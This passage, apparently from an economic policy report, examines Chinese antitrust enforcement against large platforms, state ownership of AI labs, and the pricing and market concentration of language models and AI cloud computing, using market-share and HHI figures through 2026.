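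China Mobile's new stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot also make it harder to see the state telecom operators as neutral suppliers of computing power. In a shortage, the company would have a financial reason to serve those two labs before a newcomer. None of these articles reports that it has done so.

The evidence that state ownership helps a company get chip permits is mixed. DeepSeek reportedly received permission to buy H200s in July, around the time the national AI fund became a registered shareholder. But Alibaba and ByteDance got the same permission, and neither appears among the fund's known investments. The three companies' size and technical importance explain the permits at least as well as state ownership does.

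Other state funds also hold stakes in several competing companies. The internet fund that the CAC helped found has invested in six companies that develop large models, including Unisound, ModelBest and Shengshu. This puts the CAC in the awkward position of being both a regulator and, through the fund, a backer of these companies, but it also spreads public money among companies that the biggest investors might overlook.

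### Can minority owners keep each other in check?

Mixed ownership may also help a lab, because many minority owners can prevent any one of them from taking control. Alibaba and Tencent are fierce competitors, so neither should want the other to own Moonshot outright. China Mobile and the national AI fund have their own reasons to keep the lab independent of both. A lab with several backers can also get money or machines from another backer if one becomes too demanding.

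This fits Moonshot better than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's investors can't check each other because almost none of them can vote, and its independence depends on one person, Liang. According to Jiang, Liang has told investors that DeepSeek is interested only in improving the intelligence of its models. If he changed course or agreed to sell, the minority owners could do little to stop him.

The balance among Moonshot's shareholders depends on how many investors stay. Investors sell for reasons unrelated to competition, such as a fund reaching the end of its life or a city needing cash. If enough of them sold after a listing, Alibaba or Tencent could build a controlling stake unless the founder had enough votes to resist or SAMR blocked the purchase.

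## Enforcement against the large platforms

Chinese regulators have fined several companies that benefit from state support. From late 2020 to 2022, regulators used financial, competition and data-security law against the large platforms, and SAMR has been pursuing platforms again since 2025. SAMR now has two aims that people often confuse. It tries to stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals, which helps newcomers, and to stop companies from cutting prices, which can protect those that are already ahead.

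### The 2020–22 campaign, case by case

Different agencies brought the main cases, and only some of the cases were about competition.

| Case | Area of law | Penalty (yuan) | Main change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, from November 2020 | Finance | No fine until 2023 | Reorganise under stricter financial rules |
| Alibaba, April 2021 | Abuse of dominance | 18.228 billion | Let merchants sell on rival sites |
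| Meituan, October 2021 | Abuse of dominance | 3.442 billion, plus a refund of 1.289 billion | Let restaurants use rival apps |
| Unreported mergers, 2021 | Merger control | Small fines | Report deals; in one case, give up exclusive music rights |
| Didi, July 2022 | Data security | 8.026 billion | Stop collecting and using data illegally |

The first case came in finance in November 2020, when the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share listing two days before trading was due to start. Ant arranged consumer loans for banks and supplied only about 2 percent of the money itself. Regulators had just proposed that online lenders supply at least 30 percent of each loan they made jointly with banks. Under that rule, Ant would have needed about 15 times as much of its own money for the same lending.

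The proposal addressed a real risk, since a company that earns fees on loans but bears few of the losses has a reason to lend too freely. But many investors saw the suspension as a punishment, because Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, had criticised financial regulators in a speech ten days earlier. In April 2021 the financial regulators told Ant to correct a list of problems that included unfair competition in digital payments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

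SAMR's case against Alibaba was about exclusivity. From 2015, Alibaba told merchants on its shopping sites not to open shops or join sales promotions on competing sites, a demand known in China as "choose one of two". Alibaba could monitor what merchants did elsewhere and controlled how high they ranked in its own search results.

To win the case, SAMR had to show that Alibaba was dominant. Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, a newsletter article that translates much of the decision, reports that Alibaba collected 71 percent of the service revenue of China's ten main online retail platforms in 2019. It also reports a Herfindahl index of 5,350 out of 10,000 for that market, of which Alibaba's own squared share made up 5,065.

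SAMR set the fine at 4 percent of Alibaba's sales in China in 2019:

455.712 billion × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan

China's fine against Alibaba was the largest in the history of Chinese antitrust law, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021). The legal maximum was 10 percent of annual sales, or 45.6 billion yuan.

SAMR also sent Alibaba 16 instructions that covered much more than exclusivity. Alibaba had to report its mergers, use neutral search algorithms, charge merchants fair fees and make its services work with those of other platforms. It had to send SAMR a compliance report every year for three years.

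In its decision, SAMR listed Alibaba's AI technology and its position as China's largest public cloud provider among the factors that strengthened the company's power in online retail. So the regulator already accepted in 2021 that computing power can help a company dominate another market. But none of the 16 instructions dealt specifically with the cloud business.

Meituan had used similar methods to push restaurants into exclusive contracts, charging them different commission rates and delaying their listings. SAMR fined it 3 percent of its 2020 sales in China and made it refund 1.289 billion yuan in deposits that restaurants had paid under those contracts. Figures in the State Anti-Monopoly Bureau's *Annual Report on Anti-Monopoly Enforcement in China (2021)* show that the Alibaba and Meituan fines made up 92 percent of all antitrust penalties in 2021.

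The platforms had also bought many companies without telling the regulator. In 2021 SAMR followed up more than 1,000 leads and penalised 98 such deals. The fines were trivial because the law capped them at 500,000 yuan. Fines in all 107 unreported-merger cases that year, including those outside the platform economy, totalled 72 million yuan. Alibaba's single fine was about 250 times as large.

SAMR's other merger orders mattered more. It made Tencent give up exclusive rights to online music, which Tencent had strengthened by buying a rival music company without reporting the purchase. It also banned a merger between Huya and Douyu, two sites where people watch others play video games. Tencent, which was behind the deal, is also a leading games company. SAMR reasoned that Tencent could refuse to license its games to other streaming sites and refuse to promote other companies' games on the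 merged site.

The CAC brought its case against Didi under laws on cybersecurity and personal data, though the ride-hailing company's dominance and the huge fine make it easy to mistake for an antitrust case. The agency opened a review in July 2021, two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and had app stores remove the Didi app. It fined the company a year later. Rivals gained customers while new users could not download Didi, but the case did not require Didi to treat rivals or drivers differently.

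### How much the fines changed

The State Anti-Monopoly Bureau, which is SAMR under another name, wrote in its 2021 report that exclusivity demands on platforms had largely stopped and that small merchants had gained room to grow. The regulator was assessing its own work, and a later case casts doubt on its assessment. In 2026 SAMR found that the travel company Trip.com had been imposing exclusive contracts on hotels since 2020. If that finding is right, Trip.com continued the practice for about five years after Alibaba paid a record fine for much the same thing.

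Alibaba's executives said that neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would have a material effect on its shopping business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. They had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders, but merchants may well have stayed anyway because most of the customers were there. SAMR found that 98 percent of Alibaba's shoppers came back from one year to the next.

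Market shares are a poor measure of whether the fine worked, because Alibaba's share of online retail sales was already falling. It dropped from 76 percent in 2015 to 62 percent in 2019, while the exclusivity demands were in force, so a further fall after 2021 could have been part of the same trend.

Investors lost far more than the companies paid in fines. Alibaba's fine equaled 0.4 percent of its December 2020 market value of 4.12 trillion yuan, and by October 2022 that value had fallen by about 70 percent. Slower growth, pandemic lockdowns and American threats to delist Chinese companies explain part of the decline. But the size of the gap between the fine and the loss suggests that investors worried much more about what officials might do next than about the penalties.

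### The new competition laws

China's amended Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2022. It bars companies from using data, algorithms, technology, capital or platform rules to do what the law already forbade. SAMR had already punished Alibaba for using algorithms in this way, so the clause mostly confirmed the regulator's existing approach.

The merger penalties changed much more. A company that completes a deal without approval now faces:

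- up to 5 million yuan if the deal does not harm competition, ten times the old maximum
- up to 10 percent of its yearly sales if the deal harms competition or may do so
- two to five times these amounts in especially serious cases.

For a company with Alibaba's 2019 sales, the ordinary maximum fine for a deal that harms competition rose from 500,000 yuan to more than 45 billion yuan.

The law also lets SAMR examine deals that are too small for companies to have to report, which could matter a lot for AI. Under thresholds in force since 2024, a purchase normally has to be reported only if at least two of the companies involved each have sales of more than 800 million yuan in China. A platform could therefore buy a promising lab with sales of 300 million yuan without reporting it. SAMR used the new power in July 2025, when it undid a completed merger for the first time. According to *Antitrust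 in China* (2026), a yearly review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, SAMR ordered a supplier of a drug ingredient to sell a manufacturer that the supplier had bought in 2019, even though the deal had been below the reporting threshold.

The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October 2025. It bans companies from using data, algorithms or platform rules to interfere with other companies' services, and bans platforms from making merchants sell below cost. It also bans large companies from imposing unreasonable payment terms on small ones. SAMR can generally use this law without proving that a company is dominant, which makes it well suited to policing price wars between several big companies.

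### Trip.com and the return of large fines

SAMR opened its investigation of Trip.com in January 2026, after hotels had complained for months. According to Global Times' *China's top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026), the company gave the most desirable hotels more visibility in return for exclusive contracts. Other hotels could work with rival sites but had to give Trip.com their lowest price. If Trip.com found a lower price elsewhere, its software cut the hotel's price on Trip.com to match.

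A lowest-price rule can stop competition even when every hotel is free to use every site. Suppose Trip.com charges a commission of 15 percent and a new site charges 8 percent. A hotel that wants to receive 85 yuan for a room has to charge 100 yuan on Trip.com, but could charge about 92 yuan on the new site. Under the rule, it can't offer 92 yuan there unless it offers the same price on Trip.com, where it would then receive only 78 yuan. The new site therefore can't attract customers with lower prices, however little it charges hotels.

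In July 2026 SAMR fined Trip.com 3.521 billion yuan, confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains and ordered it to return 122 million yuan to hotels (Xinhua, *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses*, 2026). Ctrip is Trip.com's main Chinese site. Trip.com's worldwide revenue in 2025 was 62.4 billion yuan (Chen, *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*, 2026). The fine was 5.6 percent of that revenue, and the fine and confiscated gains together were 8.3 percent, about double Alibaba's rate.

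The confiscation was new for a platform. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, noted after the Alibaba decision that Chinese regulators had long had the power to confiscate illegal gains but often didn't use it because the gains were hard to calculate. SAMR issued standard methods for the calculation in March 2026. A company that is only fined may still profit if its illegal conduct earns more than the fine, so confiscating the gains as well should be a stronger deterrent.

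Trip.com later announced 19 corrective measures, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). It isn't yet clear whether the measures will lower commissions. A trade association in the south-western province of Yunnan reported that commissions there had risen from 8–10 percent to 12–18 percent over several years.

In September SAMR's Beijing branch began investigating four other travel businesses: units of Meituan and Alibaba, and the booking companies Tongcheng and Tujia. *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes suspected breaches of unfair-competition law, despite its headline. SAMR has therefore acted against both the leading travel company and its main challengers, under different laws.

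SAMR's record on mergers is more mixed. In May 2026 it let Tencent buy the audio platform Ximalaya on conditions that included not raising prices, signing exclusive deals or stopping hosts from publishing elsewhere. DoNews reports that Tencent then said it would end its existing exclusive contracts for online audio. Five years earlier, SAMR had rejected Tencent's promises in the game-streaming case and banned that merger. Conditions like these can keep a market open only if SAMR checks for years that Tencent obeys them.

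SAMR also called in the freight platform Huolala in September 2025 over its use of algorithms to push down drivers' pay, but did not fine it. *Seven Platforms Fined Over 3.5 Billion Yuan* (Ma, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Huolala had stopped the practice and cut its average commission from about 11 percent to 9 percent, which should save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year.

### The food-delivery price war

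The online retailer JD.com entered food delivery in early 2025, and Alibaba expanded its own service soon after. Both used heavy discounts to take customers from Meituan, which SAMR had found dominant in 2021. CCTV reports, based on the three companies' accounts, that they spent 156.8 billion yuan more on marketing in the last nine months of 2025 and that the price war reduced their profits for the year by about 173 billion yuan. The reduction in profits was about 50 times Meituan's 2021 fine.

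Restaurants often paid for the discounts. In one promotion that Beijing's market regulator described, a restaurant contributed at least 6 yuan to a discount and the platform as little as 1 yuan. In another case, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18 yuan.

SAMR met the delivery companies twice in 2025 and asked them to compete more rationally. In January 2026 the State Council's competition commission opened a formal inquiry into the industry. Xinhua reports its finding that platforms were using their capital to grab market share and dragging merchants into subsidy schemes. In June SAMR published ten draft rules and invited comments until 17 July. The draft bars platforms from:

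- using large, long-lasting subsidies to exclude or restrict competition
- making restaurants join a promotion or pay for it
- running promotions that make restaurants sell below cost.

Platforms would also have to publish the amount and source of the money, and later assess the effects.

In the same period, SAMR separately imposed penalties totalling 3.597 billion yuan on seven shopping and delivery platforms for letting "ghost" restaurants, which do not exist at the address they give, sell food online. These penalties concerned food safety and are little evidence of how the platforms treat rivals.

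### The February summons and free money for AI users

On 13 February 2026 SAMR summoned seven platforms and warned them about cutthroat competition and aggressive promotions. The platforms were Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, JD.com, Meituan, ByteDance's video app Douyin and Alibaba's delivery service Taobao Shangou, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

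SAMR issued antitrust guidelines for platforms on the same day. Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms' Monopolistic Practices* (2026) reports that the guidelines describe eight risky kinds of behaviour, including forced exclusivity, selling below cost and collusion through algorithms. The guidelines are not binding. Separate binding rules on pricing, which took effect in April, ban platforms from demanding the lowest price from merchants, as Trip.com had done.

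The summons came while the platforms were competing for AI users. Chinese people traditionally give money in red envelopes at Lunar New Year, and the platforms used digital ones to get people to try their chatbots. Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for users of its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million for its own services. These amounts come from an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026).

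The three budgets total 4.5 billion yuan, the same as all the AI support that Shenzhen and its districts planned for 2025. More than 130 million people used the shopping features of Alibaba's Qwen in under two weeks. If Alibaba spent its whole budget on these users, it spent about 23 yuan on each. Baidu said its chatbot's monthly users quadrupled.

An independent lab would have trouble doing the same even with the money. Qwen users could spend their gifts through Alibaba's own shopping and ticketing services, so the promotion also brought Alibaba sales. A lab that only has a chatbot would have to pay another company for whatever it gave away. The giveaways may still have helped independent labs a little by introducing older people and residents of smaller cities to chatbots.

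SAMR's warning doesn't seem to have ended the promotions. Four days later, Alibaba said it would extend its Qwen promotion. The public accounts of the summons don't single out AI apps, so SAMR may have been more worried about food delivery and shopping.

### Why stopping price cuts can protect incumbents

A company may set a low price to enter a market or to drive competitors out. Suppose an established lab can serve a million tokens for 2 yuan and charges 2.50. A newcomer's cost is 3 yuan because half its machines are idle. It charges 2 yuan and at first loses 1 yuan on every million tokens. As customers arrive and fewer machines sit idle, its cost falls to 1.80 yuan and it begins to make money. A strict ban on selling below cost would have stopped the newcomer at the start, and customers would still be paying 2.50.

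Now suppose the established lab cuts its price to 1 yuan until the newcomer goes bankrupt, then raises it to 4, leaving customers much worse off. Both labs sold below cost, but only the established one could expect to raise its price later without losing customers. Economists call this predatory pricing. To detect it, a regulator has to ask who can raise prices afterwards as well as who is losing money now.

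In food delivery, the challengers, JD.com and Alibaba, probably weren't cutting prices to gain a monopoly. They were attacking the market leader, and all three companies were rich enough to survive a long price war, so none could count on having the market to itself. SAMR has a much stronger case for protecting restaurants, because a restaurant that has to fund a discount it didn't choose isn't really competing on price. The draft rules address predatory pricing and forced discounts together.

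The draft would require platforms to pay for subsidies from their own operating profits or other lawful funds, which could be particularly hard on newcomers. A new entrant has no profits to draw on, unlike Meituan, which had years of profits from food delivery before the subsidy war began. The effect depends largely on whether SAMR accepts investors' money as lawful funds.

The policy against involution can raise concentration more directly. In the first half of 2026 SAMR approved 52 mergers in cars, solar panels, batteries and other industries with severe price competition, and said it was helping companies to escape that competition. Some of these industries have too many factories, as shipbuilding had too many yards, but a merger that cuts losses by ending a price war also raises prices for buyers.

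The NDRC has used similar language about AI. In August 2025 one of its officials said that China would avoid disorderly competition in the industry and discourage provinces from copying each other. The warning was mainly about local governments investing in the same things, and preventing that would do little to protect leading labs. Those labs would gain more protection if officials began to treat cheap models as disorderly too. Officials would then discourage the below-cost sales that Gibson Dunn describes, and newcomers to the industry often have to start at a loss.

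### Did enforcement help new AI labs?

One hopeful account is that the campaign weakened the platforms and so freed merchants, talent and capital for a new generation of AI companies. The evidence for each part of this account is fairly weak, although the dates are consistent with it, since most of the new labs appeared or grew large after 2021.

Merchants gained more freedom to sell on several sites, but the companies best placed to benefit were other big shopping and video platforms, such as Pinduoduo and ByteDance's Douyin. If more merchants on Douyin meant more advertising revenue for ByteDance, the campaign helped fund one of China's biggest AI programmes.

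The founders of the leading independent labs mostly came from outside the large platforms. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, before the antitrust campaign began. Former employees of the computer-vision company SenseTime started MiniMax in late 2021. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's founder was an academic researcher who had already started another company. Some of the labs' engineers surely came from the platforms, which cut jobs in 2022, but slower growth could have caused those cuts without any antitrust case.

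The campaign could have either increased or reduced investment in chip and AI start-ups. Investors who had lost money on internet companies may have turned to chips and AI because officials approved of those sectors. But the campaign also made it harder to imagine a Chinese start-up becoming the next Alibaba, and made a sale to a platform less certain. Private venture funding fell during these years for several other reasons too, so the total doesn't show how much the campaign contributed.

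Comparing start-ups within China could help a researcher judge whether the enforcement campaign reduced investment. Before 2021, platforms often bought companies in payments, shopping and online entertainment, but rarely bought makers of chip equipment. If investment fell much more in the consumer businesses after the campaign, fear of enforcement is a likely cause, because American restrictions should have hurt the equipment makers more. The researcher would also need to count new companies separately from the money they raised, because tougher merger control might encourage more people to start companies, by making it harder for platforms to buy their rivals, while reducing what investors will pay for a share.

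The campaign may have had its clearest effect on how platforms invest in AI. Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan hold minority stakes in several labs but have taken over none of the leading ones. Merger control could be part of the reason, because it applies when a buyer gains control of a company. But founders who wanted to stay independent and could raise money from many investors would probably have limited the platforms to minority stakes anyway. A platform can also get much of what it wants from a lab through cloud contracts, which merger control doesn't cover.

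The fines did not stop the platforms from spending on AI. Alibaba was fined about $2.8 billion and later planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

### Antitrust cases over AI models and computing

SAMR has brought one major antitrust case over AI computing, against the American chipmaker Nvidia. In December 2024, SAMR opened an investigation into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, which makes equipment that links chips. It had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying its processors to China on fair terms. In September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law and the conditions of the approval. By then, the American and Chinese governments were both limiting Nvidia's sales in China.

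Merger control has also helped Chinese chip designers. When the American chip-design software company Synopsys bought Ansys in 2025, SAMR required the merged company to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms for ten years, according to Gibson Dunn. SAMR reviewed the deal even though it was too small to require reporting.

SAMR does not appear to have brought a similar case against a Chinese company over AI models or rented computing power. According to Yicai's *SAMR Concluded 13 Monopoly Cases from January to July* (2026), it concluded 13 cases of collusion or abuse of dominance in those months, and its stated priorities for the first half of the year were utilities, the internet, drug ingredients and driving schools. SAMR doesn't announce every investigation when it starts, so such a case may be under way.

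There are innocent explanations for the gap. Many companies offer language models, so a regulator can't easily prove that any of them is dominant, and a price war is an odd time to bring a monopoly case. A case over computing would be more plausible. Some platforms cancelled start-ups' cloud contracts in 2024. If one of them was dominant in some part of the computing market and cancelled the contracts because the start-ups were rivals, SAMR could have investigated it under the existing law. The platform could have answered that it needed the chips itself.

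Access to apps may become a bigger issue as chatbots turn into agents that book and buy things. In December 2025 ByteDance launched a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps, and users soon found that WeChat and Taobao restricted it. Software that can read messages and spend money does pose real security risks. But Tencent and Alibaba also have their own assistants, and a small lab's agent would be of little use if it couldn't open the apps that most people rely on. SAMR has a precedent for requiring access, having told Alibaba in 2021 to make its services work with other platforms.

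On 2 December 2026, SAMR said it would study "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one to stop it becoming a rival, China News Service reports. It also plans a fast track for reviewing mergers in industries such as chips and AI-powered robots. A fast review is usually harmless, since in 2025 SAMR banned only one of the 706 mergers it reviewed and attached conditions to five. But chipmaking is more concentrated than most industries, and a mistaken approval there would be harder for new companies to overcome.

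The same plans include action against local governments that shut out companies from elsewhere or require people to use a particular service provider. Some compute vouchers come close to such a requirement, such as those in Wuhan's Jiang'an district that work only on the district's own platform. Opening these schemes to other suppliers could help small AI companies sooner than a case against a platform would, and SAMR wouldn't have to prove that any company was dominant.

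## Entry, prices, exits and concentration among AI labs

Dozens of Chinese companies released language models in 2023, and competition has since cut the price of using one by more than 90 percent. Such entry and price cuts are hard to reconcile with a protected monopoly. But a few companies make most of the sales. Alibaba received 46.6 percent of customer spending on language models in the first half of 2026, and ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than twice as many users as its nearest rival.

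### The rush into language models and the price war

By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, according to Wang. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance developed models, as did start-ups such as Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan, and dozens of smaller companies. Many of the models were nearly identical, so their owners had little to compete on except price.

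DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024 by charging 1 yuan per million input tokens for its V2 model. ByteDance cut the price of Doubao by 99 percent that month, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, as Lin (2026) recounts in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. Wang finds that the competition cut what companies pay to call a model from their own software by more than 90 percent. Use of models on public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024. In 2026 DeepSeek made permanent its 75 percent cut to the price of V4-Pro.

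The average price has nevertheless gone up. TMTPost's *Volcano Engine and Alibaba's Two "Firsts" in Model Services* (2026), using data from the research firm IDC, puts it at about 3.7 yuan per million tokens in the first half of 2026, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Much of the rise comes from video. ByteDance charges 46 yuan per million tokens for its Seedance 2.0 video model, so a 15-second clip costs about 14 yuan. By TMTPost's estimate, video made up 3 to 4 percent of tokens but a third of revenue.

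The same figures give a rough price for text. Language models earned 47 percent of 10.63 billion yuan, or 5.0 billion, and accounted for at most 2,782 trillion tokens:

5.0 billion / 2,782 trillion = 1.80 yuan per million tokens

This is a minimum, because some of those tokens were for images and sound. If nearly all of the previous year's tokens were text, the average price of text has fallen by no more than about a tenth since then. Labs kept cutting their list prices, but customers may have moved to newer, more expensive models. The large savings came mostly in the first year of the price war.

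### Who has left

Financial commentators in China often say that 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years, and Wang repeats the figure. It is about 600 times the number of language models in 2023, so very few of these companies can have been labs.

The 80,000 figure depends heavily on what counts as an AI company. Lin puts the number of Chinese AI firms at 5,100, while Beraja and colleagues found 1.4 million using a keyword search. If the 80,000 figure uses a similarly broad definition, it is less than 6 percent of the 1.4 million over two years, which could be ordinary turnover among small businesses.

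Company registrations also miss the exits that matter most here, because a lab can stop training large models without closing. Chinese media used to call six start-ups the "AI tigers", and two of them have pulled back:

- **01.AI**, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training its largest models in early 2025. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and the company turned to building products for businesses.
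- **Baichuan** narrowed its work to medicine.

The other four are Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, all of which Wang lists among the labs now finding customers abroad. At least one lab has been taken over. In June 2023 Meituan paid about 2.1 billion yuan for Light Year, which a Meituan co-founder had started a few months earlier. Wang writes that many other model companies are raising money at lower valuations, changing their business or shutting down, but doesn't name or count them.

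Weak labs seem to give up even though cities have reasons to keep local companies alive. Open-weight models make giving up easier, because a company that stops training can keep its customers by building on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's published models. The platforms have taken over some of what the other labs left behind, including 01.AI's researchers and all of Light Year.

### Fifteen organisations with very large open models

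Many Chinese organisations can still train a large model. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Fifteen were in China, four in the United States and eight elsewhere. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face. Their report is a draft with some sources still to be added, so the numbers may change.

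The count covers only models with public weights. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its models but doesn't publish their weights, so the four American organisations are a small part of American capacity. A Chinese company that keeps its largest model private is missing too. The count doesn't separate independent labs from platforms and state institutes, and size is a weak guide to quality or use.

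The fact that 15 organisations give away models of this size is better evidence about entry within China than about China's position against the United States. A country with one protected AI champion would not have so many. An application company can choose among these models without anyone's permission, and if one developer starts charging for its next model, the others' published models remain available.

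### How concentrated the sales are

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

IDC's shares of language-model revenue for the first half of 2026, in Wallstreetcn's *IDC: Alibaba Cloud Has 46.6% of China's Language-Model Market*, are 46.6 percent for Alibaba, 10.6 percent for Zhipu and 10.2 percent for ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. These three contribute

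46.6² + 10.6² + 10.2² = 2,172 + 112 + 104 = 2,388

The other 32.6 percent belongs to companies with no more than 10.2 percent each. They add almost nothing to the HHI if they are all tiny, and 316 points if they are as large as possible (three with 10.2 percent and one with 2 percent). The HHI is therefore between about 2,390 and 2,700, roughly what four equal companies would produce.

The table applies the same method to other markets. Its AI cloud market shares come from two competing research firms, Frost & Sullivan, as reported by IT168, and Omdia, as reported in GMT8 Press's *International authoritative report* (2025). The token shares come from Yicai Global (2025).

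| Market | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud, first half of 2025 (Omdia) | Alibaba 35.8%, ByteDance 14.8%, Huawei 13.1%, Tencent 7% | 1,720–1,920 |
| AI cloud, 2025 (Frost & Sullivan) | Alibaba 40.1%, Baidu 16.6%, ByteDance 13.4%, SenseTime 7.1% | 2,110–2,270 |
| Language models by revenue, first half of 2026 (IDC) | Alibaba 46.6%, Zhipu 10.6%, ByteDance 10.2% | 2,390–2,700 |
| Language models by tokens on public clouds, first half of 2025 (IDC) | ByteDance 49%, Alibaba 27%, Baidu 17% | 3,420–3,470 |

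By this measure, sales of language models are more concentrated than shipments of AI chips, for which TechNode's figures give an HHI of about 2,040 to 2,090. Although many organisations publish models and few make good chips, publishing a model is much easier than winning paying customers for it.

Which company leads also depends on the measure. On 29 October 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba both announced that they had come first in the same IDC report. ByteDance had 45.1 percent of all revenue from model services, while Alibaba led when only language models were counted. TMTPost estimates that about 89 percent of ByteDance's model revenue came from video and other non-text services, where Alibaba sells very little. IDC's 2025 figures ranked the companies by tokens, and ByteDance led.

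Zhipu's second place, worth about 530 million yuan in half a year, is the best sign that an independent lab can compete for paying customers. An AI-generated brief on the same report, published by the financial site JRJ, doesn't list DeepSeek in the top five. DeepSeek's prices are low, and other companies can host its models and keep the revenue, so its influence on the market is probably much larger than its sales.

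These shares cover only sales to outside customers, and the platforms also use their own models heavily. Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to ifeng's *Doubao Models Reach 180 Trillion Tokens a Day* (2026). At that rate, they would process as many tokens in 16 days as IDC counted for the whole market in the first half of 2026. Most of ByteDance's use must therefore fall outside the market IDC measures, much of it presumably in ByteDance's own apps.

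### Alibaba's growing lead in computing

Alibaba is also pulling ahead in the AI cloud, where labs rent machines. JRJ's *Alibaba Cloud Has 42% of China's Full-Stack AI Cloud Market* (2026) reports that Frost & Sullivan put its share at 40.1 percent in 2025 and 42 percent in the first half of 2026, more than the next three companies combined. Omdia's figures, which Alibaba Cloud (2026) publicised, also show a rise, from 35.8 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38.1 percent for the full year. The two firms disagree about who comes second, so they are probably measuring slightly different markets.

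New customers haven't diluted the leader's share, even though the market Frost & Sullivan measures more than doubled in a year, to 58.1 billion yuan for the half-year. This is probably because chips are scarce, so a company that already has a lot of machines can take new orders while others turn them away.

Challengers can still enter the market if they are large enough. In cloud services for carmakers, ByteDance rose from outside the top five in early 2024 to second place by the first half of 2026, according to ifeng. It gained at the expense of other large companies, namely Huawei, Tencent and Baidu, while the market leader, Alibaba, increased its share from 35.7 percent in late 2024 to 45.1 percent in early 2026.

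China's wider cloud market is less concentrated than America's. In late 2025 Alibaba had 37 percent of it, Huawei 17 percent and Tencent about 10 percent, according to Compare the Cloud's *China's cloud market hits $14.7bn quarter as AI demand broadens*. Together the three had about 64 percent, while Jernite and colleagues put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 84 percent of the US cloud offering a year earlier.

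### Users and apps

Doubao had 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to data from the company QuestMobile cited in ifeng's *QuestMobile Ranks AI Apps by Users* (2026). These numbers can't be used as market shares because many people use more than one app. The three figures add up to 679 million, but only 499 million people used any AI app of this kind in June, according to Yang Liang's *QuestMobile's 2026 Half-Year Report on China's Mobile Internet* (2026). Users can also switch between the apps for free.

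How often people open each app gives a better idea. In September the average Doubao user opened it 72 times and the average DeepSeek user 65.9 times, National Business Daily reports. JRJ gives 38.7 for Tencent's Yuanbao, 26.2 for Moonshot's Kimi and fewer than 20 for Qwen. Combining these with the earlier user numbers gives a rough monthly total:

- Doubao: 382 million × 72.0 = 27.5 billion uses
- DeepSeek: 130 million × 65.9 = 8.6 billion
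- Qwen: 167 million × at most 20 = at most 3.3 billion

Doubao would have about 70 percent of the use among these three apps. Its share of the whole market is lower, since that also includes Yuanbao, Kimi and many smaller apps.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Douyin group each reach more than 98 percent of China's 1.28 billion mobile internet users through their apps, so they can offer a chatbot to almost all of them, but getting people to keep using it is harder. Despite Alibaba's Lunar New Year gifts, Qwen's users open it less often than users of any other app with a published figure above. DeepSeek has no shopping site or social network, yet its users spend the most time with it, 136.7 minutes a month.

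DeepSeek's example is hard to follow because consumer chatbots in China earn so little. More than 200 million people use Doubao every day, but ifeng, citing LatePost, reports that the app brought in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026. That is under 0.005 yuan per user per day. ByteDance can cover Doubao's costs with money from its advertising business. A lab without another source of income would need investors willing to fund a free service for years.

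### What the platforms can spend

Alibaba's three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI equipment averages nearly 130 billion a year, almost 70 percent more than in 2024, according to China Banking News. In May 2026, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AI growth came before profit and that Alibaba would probably spend "far, far" more than its earlier target, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). Alibaba had just reported its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of its spending on AI.

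DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 raised more than one year's spending under Alibaba's original plan. Moonshot's July round raised less than a fifth of that annual amount. Alibaba can also draw on income every year, while a lab has to persuade investors again for each round.

Alibaba can earn money even when a competing lab takes a customer from Qwen, because that lab may rent its computing from Alibaba. Alibaba's AI products brought in about 21.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and TMTPost estimates that roughly an eighth of that came from selling access to models. Much of the rest came from computing. Concentration in computing therefore matters more for the labs' independence than a low ranking in model sales.

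### What caused the rivalry

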